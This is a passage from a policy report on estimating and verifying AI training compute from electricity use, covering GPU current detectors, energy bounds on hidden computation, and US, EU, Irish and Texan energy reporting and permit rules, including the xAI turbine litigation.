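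A more basic problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the chip's readings, and could falsify them or replay readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if hardware protects the readings from tampering. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. The first cluster at Colossus 2 would need 110,000 probes if every GPU had its own.

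### Checking for undeclared work

Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach proposed by Scher and Thiergart that needs no such examples. The operator declares what a chip will run, the verifier records the chip's current during that work, and a detector later flags anything that looks different.

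Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector repeatedly splits the recordings at random, and an unusual one tends to end up alone after only a few splits. It checks overlapping five-second periods that start one second apart. Separate recordings determine how unusual a period must be for the detector to flag it. An alarm starts when the detector flags three out of five consecutive periods.

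Kimpson hid 188 training episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, among inference. The detector found all of them, typically after 3 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the detector rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

It raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It was generating text for just 0.475 hours, or 28.5 minutes, during which there were no alarms. When no events occur in a period, a standard estimate of the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by its length:

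3 ÷ 0.475 hours = 6.3 alarms an hour

The test results are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 150 false alarms a day on a single busy chip. The final day of tests included no prompt reading, so the false-alarm rate for that work is unknown.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same chip also found all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of text generation. The main advantage of checking declared work is that it does not require anticipating each disguise. But the recordings did not include the disguise that had been hardest for the earlier classifiers, and none of the disguises was designed to defeat this detector.

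#### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on the quality of its recordings of declared work. If they leave out one type of permitted work entirely, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier would quickly notice that something was wrong. When Kimpson left out idle time and prompt reading in one test, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

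Other mistakes produce no warning, including one that an honest verifier could make. When Kimpson used idle time to set the detector's threshold but left idle time out of the recordings the detector learned from, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training a model while the verifier made the recordings. In one test, when about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold contained training, the detector missed one kind of training completely. The verifier would therefore need to control what the chip runs while the recordings are made. It could also run known training later to check that the detector responds, but a corrupted detector could pass this check, because the one in the test still flagged more than 99% of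 ordinary training.

The recordings also have to cover several days. Detectors based on a few minutes of recording from one session flagged an average of 29% of permitted text generation on other days. A company that serves many models and updates them often would need recordings of each new workload. Kimpson used one model with 168 million parameters, so the experiment does not show how much work this would take at a commercial site.

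An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI calculations, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update to the model. The verifier would have to follow up an alarm with questions or an inspection.

The table compares the four sets of tests. The percentages measure different things, so they do not rank the methods.

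| Study | Source of readings | Readings per second | Main result | Hardest concealment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site supply | At least 2 | 96 to 100% of openly run training found at 1% false alarms | 87% of runs found within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's cables | About 10 million | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
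| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside nine types of chip | 1 | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43 to 87% |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's cables | About 200,000 | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden episodes found |

### How much computing fits one energy reading

Measuring the amount of computation is harder because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an A100 multiplying large tables of numbers used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

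The number format had the largest effect on energy use, changing it by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. The location of the data in the chip's memory changed it by only 4%, although it would probably matter more for work that moves more data. The chip's voltage also affects energy use, but it could not be varied in the experiment, and its effect was estimated at a factor of about 1.5.

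Suppose a chip uses 200 watts for computation for an hour, or 720,000 joules. It performs 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations if each takes 19.5 picojoules, and 9.2 × 10¹⁷, about 25 times as many, if each takes 0.786 picojoules. Even a perfect energy meter gives the same reading in both cases.

#### Deriving the limit

A verifier can reduce this uncertainty by asking the operator to declare its work. Suppose the verifier knows how many operations the declared work takes and has confirmed its number format. The total energy is:

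energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead is the power that the chip draws even when it is not computing. The verifier does not know the exact energy per operation or the exact overhead, so it has to accept any total that honest work could explain. The most room for hidden work arises when the declared work and the overhead use as little energy as possible, while the verifier must allow for the highest plausible values. The energy limit is then:

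hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

It is easier to express both kinds of work as a share of the machine's full capacity, which is the number of operations it could complete in the same period using the declared format. If u is the declared share, the energy limit becomes:

hidden share ≤ s × u + b

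Here s represents how much hidden work could fit within the uncertainty about the energy used by declared work. It is the range of energy per declared operation divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation. Similarly, b represents how much hidden work could fit within the uncertainty about overhead power. It is the range of overhead power divided by the power needed to run hidden operations at the declared format's peak rate.

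Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share u of the period, which leaves 1 − u. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs g times as fast as the declared one, the time limit is:

hidden share ≤ g × (1 − u)

More declared work raises the energy limit but lowers the time limit. The greatest amount of hidden work is possible where the two are equal:

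s × u + b = g × (1 − u), so u = (g − b) ÷ (s + g)

Putting this value of u into either limit gives:

largest hidden share = g(s + b) ÷ (s + g)

This formula applies when b is smaller than g, as it is here.

#### The result for an A100

For 16-bit declared work, the measured energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden work with 8-bit integers cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the uncertainty in the overhead was 41.2 watts. The A100's published peak rates are 312 trillion operations a second for the declared format and 624 trillion for the hidden one. The inputs are therefore:

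s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 ÷ 159 = 0.26

g = 624 ÷ 312 = 2

largest hidden share = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The hidden work could thus exceed what the machine could do in the declared format over the whole period, because the hidden format is twice as fast. At the worst point, the declared work uses 42% of the machine's time, and the other 58% is enough for 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

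The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, and a real operator may be unable to reach it. The lowest energy for hidden work came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. The calculation also assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all reach their lowest energy at the same time. The limit falls to 0.91 with the peak rates that Kimpson and colleagues measured instead of the published ones. If the hidden work has to use the same 16-bit format as the declared work, the limit is 0.66.

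One schedule hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The worst case for this chip and this kind of verifier is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, if the measurements cover the full range of energy use. It could be higher if an operator can also vary the chip's voltage.

In the earlier example, 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so their full capacity over that period is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the A100 result carried over to that cluster, a hidden share of 0.41 of capacity would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the whole example run.

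### What it would take to narrow the limit

A verifier can lower the limit by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it, and g stays at 2 throughout.

| Added condition | s | b | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter, with the declared format confirmed | 2.137 | 0.259 | 1.16 |
| Verifier reruns the declared work and knows the original chip's clock speed and data location | 0.098 | 0.259 | 0.34 |
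| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as tested parts of a real language model | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.071 |
| Chip stays loaded and ready throughout | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work shows how much energy it should have used, which nearly eliminates s. The calculation assumes that this estimate is off by 0.05 picojoules per operation when applied to the operator's chip. Tests on four A100s of the same model support an error of about that size, but it could be larger with different chips or cooling systems. With an error of 0.2 picojoules per operation, the limit would be about 0.54.

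The verifier must also know the chip's clock speed, because it is linked to the voltage and therefore to the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know it, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, but say no method is ready for use.

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on assuming that the operator's calculations use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, instead of the energy needed to multiply zeros. The 2.53 figure is based on two 8-bit versions of a layer from a real language model. The assumption is more realistic for useful AI work, but an operator might find a calculation that uses less energy and still helps to train a model.

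The energy measurements all came from the A100's internal counter. An external meter would also measure cooling and electrical losses, which would widen the uncertainty in the overhead and raise b. Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to divide declared and hidden work among thousands of chips.

Even the strictest result could leave room for a hidden run large enough to matter to a regulator. Over 100 days, 5.9% of the H100 cluster's capacity would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If those operations counted towards the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the run could exceed it by half and still be consistent with the energy reading.

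## Laws and permits that already apply to a cluster's power

A verifier cannot tell from power readings alone how much computing a site does, so it also needs records of who owns the chips, what type they are and what work they do. Operators already have to give governments some records, though mostly about electricity. Some laws require operators to report their energy use regularly. Others require them to get permission before building a power plant or connecting to the grid, and others require them to cut demand in an emergency. Governments wrote nearly all these laws to protect the grid, control electricity prices or limit air pollution.

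### Energy reports in the EU

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year to a database that the European Commission runs. The reports include installed IT power, total energy use, water use, floor area and use of renewable energy. The Commission publishes only combined figures, and a 2024 regulation keeps the entries for individual sites confidential. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

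The threshold is low enough to cover almost any cluster that could train a large model. LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer, is at about 14 times the threshold. Off-grid sites have the same duty to report as grid-connected ones, because the threshold depends on the equipment inside the building. But operators do not have to report what their computers are for, so the figures for an AI cluster and a bank's data centre could be nearly identical.

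The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document the known or estimated energy consumption of the model, rather than of the building, along with the training time and the computation used to train the model. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation but has to keep it confidential. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they count as posing a systemic risk.

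The duty applies to the model rather than the site, so it covers a model trained at an off-grid site in Texas if the developer offers it in the EU. It generally does not cover a model used only inside the company. The declared energy can also be checked against the declared computation. The earlier example run used 98 GWh for 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3.5 picojoules per operation. If a developer declared the same energy but only 10²⁵ FLOP, the result would be 35 picojoules, which would be high enough to justify asking the developer about it. This check does not work if the developer calculated the energy from the declared computation, as the Act allows when the actual consumption is unknown.

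### Energy statistics in the United States

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, collects most of its electricity data from power plants and utilities. EIA (2025) lists ten such surveys, including Form EIA-860 on existing and planned generators. That form's instructions have long limited it to grid-connected plants of at least 1 MW, so a fully off-grid gas plant could be missing from the data. Form EIA-861 covers utilities' sales, so it would miss an off-grid data centre, which buys no electricity from a utility.

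In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a survey of data centres. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey, Form EIA-872, would start in 2027 and cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. In its notice, EIA does not list the questions or say whether answering would be mandatory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

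The proposed threshold depends on IT capacity, so it would include off-grid sites. It is also a tenth of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider practical to detect in satellite images. But EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on the confidentiality of official statistics. The same law generally bars agencies from using an identifiable respondent's answers for regulation or enforcement, so an AI regulator could not use the survey to check a particular company's cluster.

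EIA prepared for the survey with three pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in those places. The pilots had to be voluntary under the federal approval EIA used for them, according to a letter from the Department of Energy (2026). Lawmakers told EIA in a U.S. Senate letter that it already has the authority to demand more, citing a 1974 law that lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". They also wanted the results made public.

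Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports that EIA used emergency powers in 2024 to start a survey of cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive. Other companies might respond to energy surveys in the same way.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, requires EIA to expand Form EIA-861 to cover computing sites, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). If only utilities fill in the form, as they do now, it will still omit off-grid sites.

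### Cluster reports under the 2023 executive order

For 15 months, the United States had a reporting rule for AI clusters themselves. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and total computing power of their largest clusters. The requirement covered clusters in a single data centre with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

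For H100s doing dense 16-bit calculations, the threshold works out at:

10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips

Those chips would need a facility of 176 to 205 MW. But the order did not specify a number format, and at the 8-bit rate half as many chips would reach the threshold. The first Colossus had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. If they were all H100s, the cluster was just below the threshold at the 16-bit rate and nearly twice the threshold at the 8-bit rate.

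The order came closer than any energy law to giving a verifier what it needs, because it required companies to describe the network and the computing power regardless of where the electricity came from. But the reports relied on the companies' own figures, and the government did not have to publish the reports.

### Air permits

In the United States, a developer that wants to burn gas at its site usually needs an air permit. Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant generally needs the strictest type of construction permit if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, or 100 tons for some types of plant. Smaller plants often need only a simpler state permit. A state or local agency receives the application, which is normally public and lists the equipment.

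The threshold is set in tons of pollution, so the rule applies to some technologies at much lower capacities than others. A lawsuit over the gas turbines at Southaven alleges that 495 MW of them could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. At that rate, a plant of about 73 MW would reach the 250-ton threshold. Fuel cells emit far less, which helps explain how one Texas developer got a permit for 560 MW of them in under a month.

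An off-grid gas plant needs an air permit, just as a grid-connected one does. A data centre that draws all its power from the grid needs an air permit only for its backup generators. Air permits are therefore most informative about off-grid sites, which electricity records are most likely to miss. A reactor or dam beside an off-grid cluster would need other licences but would leave no comparable record with an air agency.

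### The dispute over xAI's turbines

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has started two data centres on gas turbines without air permits. The first case was in Memphis. In June 2025, The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reported that the first Colossus had been running turbines since the previous year under an exemption of up to 364 days. xAI had applied to the county health department for a permit covering 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, said there were as many as 35.

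The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue over air pollution from xAI's turbines. xAI removed 20 of the turbines and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

By then the company was preparing a larger plant in Southaven for Colossus 2. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator described the turbines there as "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, and told the company that it needed no air permits, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

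The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue polluters. According to the complaint, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), at least 27 turbines were on site a week before the suit. The NAACP wants the court to stop xAI from running the turbines unless they go through the state's permit process.

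The plant grew while the case was under way. It had 59 turbines in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), and 69 by October. The NAACP's side now estimates potential emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about three times the figure in the complaint. The number of turbines has grown by a factor of 2.6 since the complaint, so the two estimates are roughly consistent, but both come from the NAACP's side.

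In June, the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the data centre was vital to national security, partly because the armed forces had used xAI's Grok model in operations in Iran. It also claimed that the federal government alone could end a citizen's lawsuit under the Act.

Judge Debra Brown let the department join on 19 October but refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant to let citizens sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, she also considered the national security concerns irrelevant to the question before her.

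xAI's own attempt to have the case dismissed failed on 30 October. The company had argued that its turbines were mobile sources and so exempt from permits, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. Brown rejected all three arguments. On the first, she found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan.

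The case can now proceed, but no court has decided whether xAI broke the law. When Brown issued the October ruling, she had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines before a trial. Such an order would threaten Colossus 2 less now than in the summer because of TVA's new grid connection.

Federal policy on the exemption is also unsettled. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to streamline air rules for data centres and their power plants, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order To Facilitate Data Center Development* (2025). Truthout reports that EPA contradicted xAI's reading of the exemption in January 2026, but the law firm Frantz Ward has since described EPA as moving to regulate data-centre turbines as mobile sources.

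The outcome affects how early outsiders can learn about a plant. If turbines on trailers need a permit before construction, a public application will exist before they arrive, but if they are exempt, the first evidence may be a photograph of them already running.

Even a temporary exemption can last for much of a cluster's useful life. Mississippi allows the turbines to operate for up to 12 months, and it gave some of them five more months because the permanent plant was late. The first arrived in August 2025, and SpaceX has until July 2027 to remove the last. If the time limit runs separately for each turbine, a company can run a temporary plant for nearly two years by continuing to bring in new ones.

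### Permission to use the US grid

The federal government and the states share control over new grid connections. FERC regulates interstate transmission, while states regulate the sale of electricity to final customers. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's control.

After the Susquehanna dispute, FERC wrote general rules for data centres that connect beside a power plant in PJM's region. Its order of December 2025 created three ways for them to use the grid, which Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains:

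- A site that wants full grid service can take whatever power is available while it waits for grid upgrades.
- A site can contract for a fixed number of megawatts and may not draw more.
- A site can contract for power that the grid may interrupt.

Every such site also has to pay for certain services even when it draws no energy. One of these is black start, the ability to restart the grid after a total blackout.

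National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that FERC upheld most of this order on 18 June 2026. FERC also told the other grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for large users are adequate or propose new ones. The Energy Department had suggested national rules for connections above 20 MW, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC did less than the administration wanted.

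None of these rules apply to a data centre with no grid connection, but they do apply to one with its own plant and a small grid connection. Such a site may also face higher transmission charges. A customer can sometimes subtract the output of its own generators when calculating these charges, but PJM's new rules restrict this above 50 MW. The interruptible service limits the increase for a site that rarely needs the grid.

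#### PJM's register of large users

In July 2026, PJM proposed a register of large electricity users in its region and a plan to reduce their supply during shortages (Aton 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's wider plan for large users, which would have cut power first to those without matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

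FERC approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to the register, 商傳媒 reports. The Energy Department wanted PJM to be able to track continuously whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The tracking was meant to ensure that the right customers were charged for new power plants. The same information would help a verifier separate real clusters from the many projects that never open.

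#### Paying for new supply

Under BAAJA, federal regulators will require new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. A developer can therefore comply by building a plant that leaves few records with a utility.

The law may also limit what a future government can do with permits granted by earlier ones. A version introduced in September would generally have stopped federal agencies from revoking approvals or interfering with a project's full-capacity operation, according to National Law Review's *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). It allowed exceptions for court orders, violations of the law and some urgent harms. Congress amended the bill before passing it, but critics still objected to the final version's protection of permits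 from earlier administrations, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), would reward off-grid sites more directly. It would require an existing data centre that takes any of its energy from the grid to get a federal certificate showing that it does not raise other customers' rates. The bill has not become law.

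### Ireland's requirement to bring generation

Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin. In December 2025, the energy regulator set conditions for connecting new data centres. Each must provide power plants or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its demand on the grid. These must also take part in the wholesale electricity market, which lets the grid draw on them.

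After a six-year transition period, new data centres must also match at least 80% of their annual electricity use with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. A site with an average load of 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year, so it would need 701 GWh from these projects. Supplying that would take about 267 MW of wind capacity, if the wind farms produce 30% of their capacity on average.

These conditions apply only to sites with a grid connection. In a 2022 policy statement, the Irish government also discouraged off-grid ("islanded") data centres because of their emissions and use of gas.

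The Irish policy both helps and hinders a verifier. The grid companies learn the size of the data centre and its power plant, but each new site also gets generation that could keep it running without the grid.

### Texas: duties during a shortage and a pause on approvals

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, applies to customers that want to connect 75 MW or more to the state's main grid. They must disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in Texas, which helps planners avoid counting one project several times. They must also report backup generation that can carry at least half of their load.

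The law also imposes duties after a site opens. In an emergency, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, can require large customers to switch to backup generators or reduce their demand. Sites connected after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when rolling blackouts begin. This equipment can cut off an individual cluster, but the law allows its use only for a shortage of electricity. Off-grid sites have no such equipment because the utility supplies none of their power.

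Governor Greg Abbott went further on 3 August 2026 by pausing new data-centre connections until state regulators finished an audit. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had by then asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, with about 90% of the requests coming from data centres. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays. Many others faced no delay, including sites that supply all their own power and so needed no grid approval.

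Seven weeks later, Abbott extended the pause to the state's environmental regulator. According to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026), he issued the order on 21 September with no fixed end date. Because the regulator issues air permits, the pause now also covered gas plants that power data centers off the grid. The order suited these plants poorly, because their permits had to wait for an audit of projects applying for grid connections.

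The environmental regulator was reviewing data-centre permits again by 18 November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). The episode shows that a state can delay clusters of both kinds, but Texas needed two agencies to do so, and neither order affected sites that were already running.

Developers had to tell the auditors how much power they would use, whether they would generate it themselves, who would finance the project and who would control it, according to FOX 26's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* (2026). They also had to cover water, cooling, noise, traffic and tax incentives. Texas could therefore learn who owns a cluster and how much power it will draw without learning which chips it contains or whether it will train models.

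Nationally, NERC has asked FERC to approve reliability standards for computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards would cover how data centres behave on the grid, including sudden switches to backup power like those in Virginia.

### How much training fits below the thresholds

The thresholds are in units of power, so the table can show how much training a site could do while staying just below each one. It assumes H100s running at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, an IT power of 1.45 kW per chip and, for the two grid thresholds, a PUE of 1.2.

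| Threshold | H100s | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW of IT power (EU energy reports) | 345 | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| 1 MW of IT power (proposed US survey) | 690 | 14 months | 12 years |
| 50 MW at the site (PJM register) | 28,700 | 10 days | 102 days |
| 75 MW at the site (Texas Senate Bill 6) | 43,100 | 7 days | 68 days |

The grid thresholds are too high for AI oversight. A company in Texas could reach ten times the EU's training threshold in about ten weeks without becoming a large customer under Senate Bill 6. With the GB200 chips at Colossus 2, it would take about 40 days. The statistical thresholds are low enough to cover such sites, but they would also cover more than a thousand ordinary data centres.

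### Whether to add questions about AI

Adding AI questions to an existing form would cost operators little. EIA estimates that its survey would cost respondents $1.16 million a year in total, or about $830 per data centre. Even if the new questions doubled that cost, it would be tiny compared with the $11.6 million a year that one megawatt of GPU capacity brings in at the rate Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius.

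The answers could remove the largest uncertainties in estimating a cluster's training from its power. An operator could report the number and type of its AI chips, how many can work on one job, and the size of its largest training run in the past year. The type of chip changed the earlier estimate by a factor of 2.5, and the share of chips used for training changed it by a factor of 10.

Congress has also extended energy statistics before when circumstances changed. *Information is Power* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that Congress created EIA's forerunner in 1976, when the country faced restricted energy supplies. The report argues that growing demand from data centres now justifies more disclosure. This is a more direct argument for collecting data on electricity than on training runs.

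EIA's legal authority covers energy, so a company could argue in court that questions about its models fall outside that authority. A survey that two cryptocurrency companies could stop in court would be an unreliable basis for AI oversight. Energy agencies also have little expertise in judging whether a description of a training run is plausible, so they would probably have to pass the answers to an AI regulator. The confidentiality law makes it hard for EIA to share its survey answers in this way.

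The loss of confidentiality is a more serious problem than the paperwork. A competitor could learn a lot about a company's next model from the number of chips working on it, and a list of the largest clusters and their power supplies would help saboteurs. Publishing only totals, as the EU and EIA do, protects companies but leaves an outside verifier with nothing to check. A better compromise would be for companies to give site-level answers to a regulator that can inspect, with only the totals published.

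Operators would also be supplying all these answers themselves, so the answers would help verification only if somebody checked them against chip sales, permits or meter readings and could punish false statements. Operators of military clusters might never answer. The EU exempts data centres that serve only defence. Judging by the Justice Department's argument in the xAI case, a government may try to protect a commercial cluster on the same grounds.

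The risk that questions will push developers off the grid depends on whether the questions are attached to a grid connection or to IT capacity. Few companies would spend billions on a power plant just to avoid answering questions, and most of those building off-grid are doing so to avoid years of waiting. But a developer that already has a choice might prefer to go off-grid if that meant no questions, no emergency cuts and fewer charges, and one that wants to hide a training run certainly would. Questions attached to a grid connection would miss those sites. Attaching them to IT capacity, as the EU's energy reports do, would remove the incentive to leave the grid to avoid them, because off-grid sites would have to answer them too.

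### Coverage of grid-connected and off-grid sites

Rules that depend on a grid connection don't apply to off-grid sites, but rules that depend on equipment, emissions or the model itself do. The table lists each rule's status in late 2026.

| Rule and status | Threshold | Who gets the information | Public? | Off-grid site covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports, in force | 500 kW of IT power | European Commission and member states | Mostly totals | Yes |
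| EU AI Act documentation, in force for new models | General-purpose models | AI Office, on request | No | Yes, if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| US Form EIA-872, proposed | 1 MW of IT power | EIA | Totals only | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10²⁰ operations per second | Commerce Department | No | Yes, while in force |
| US air permits, in force | Depends on emissions | State or local agency | Usually | Yes, if it burns fuel |
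| PJM register, approved | 50 MW | PJM, from utilities | Customer data usually confidential | No |
| FERC rules for sites beside power plants, in force in PJM | Depends on the connection | PJM and FERC | Filings mostly public | No |
| Irish generation requirement, in force | New grid connections | Grid companies and regulator | Partly, through planning files | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 6, in force | 75 MW | Utility and ERCOT | Customer data usually confidential | No |
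| NERC standards for computing sites, proposed | 50 MW at 100 kilovolts or more | Grid reliability bodies | Standards public, site data usually not | No |

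## Limiting or cutting a cluster's power

Some existing laws apply to a cluster's power supply, but none limits it in order to slow AI training. A government with that aim could cap the electricity a site uses, restrict the sale of generating equipment, or disconnect the site. Each measure would need different legal powers. Most published proposals for restraining AI target chips or companies rather than electricity.

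### Proposals for a power cap

The closest published proposal would limit whole countries. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post about a possible agreement between the United States and China, calls for "limits on how many GW of additional data centers can be built". The post argues that AI systems able to improve themselves would need a huge amount of added capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Inspectors would visit declared sites of a gigawatt or more, as they visit nuclear facilities, and keep count of the chips.

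A limit on additional gigawatts would not stop companies from replacing the chips in buildings they already have. In the earlier comparison, moving from the H100 to the GB200 cut the power needed for the same run by 41%. A company that refitted an old site with newer chips could therefore do about 1.7 times as much computing with the same power, without using any of its country's allowance.

To limit AI's environmental costs, *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) recommends making "caps on total electricity use" a condition for approving new data centres. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, instead consider an agreement that sets a "maximum computing capacity limit" for each data centre. They would use energy readings only as a rough check, probably good enough to catch large violations.

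The 20 MW figure in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* helps define which sites the bill covers. It is not a cap, because existing sites could keep running at any power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill in March 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. It covers a site above 20 MW if the site has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack, and a site of any size if it develops or runs AI models "at scale".

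None of these proposals would set a megawatt limit for an individual site to restrain training. The moratorium bill contains two ideas that such a limit would need. It treats adjacent or connected sites under common control as one, so an operator could not avoid the bill by dividing its campus into separate sites. It also covers upgrades, which would stop companies from refitting old sites if courts interpreted "upgrades" to include replacing chips.

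### How much training a cap allows

The earlier example run used 98 GWh for 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3.5 picojoules per FLOP. This figure covers everything behind the facility's meter, including cooling. A site that draws 100 MW for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, uses:

100,000,000 W × 31,500,000 s = 3.15 × 10¹⁵ joules

At 3.5 picojoules per FLOP, that much energy is enough for about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 90 times the EU's threshold. At 2 picojoules, close to the figure for the same run on GB200 chips, it is enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Also switching those chips from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double the total to about 3 × 10²⁷.

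The table uses the same calculation in reverse to show the power cap that would keep a site below a given amount of training in one year if all its chips were used for training.

| Limit on training in a year | Cap at 3.5 picojoules per FLOP | Cap at 2 picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.11 MW | 0.06 MW |
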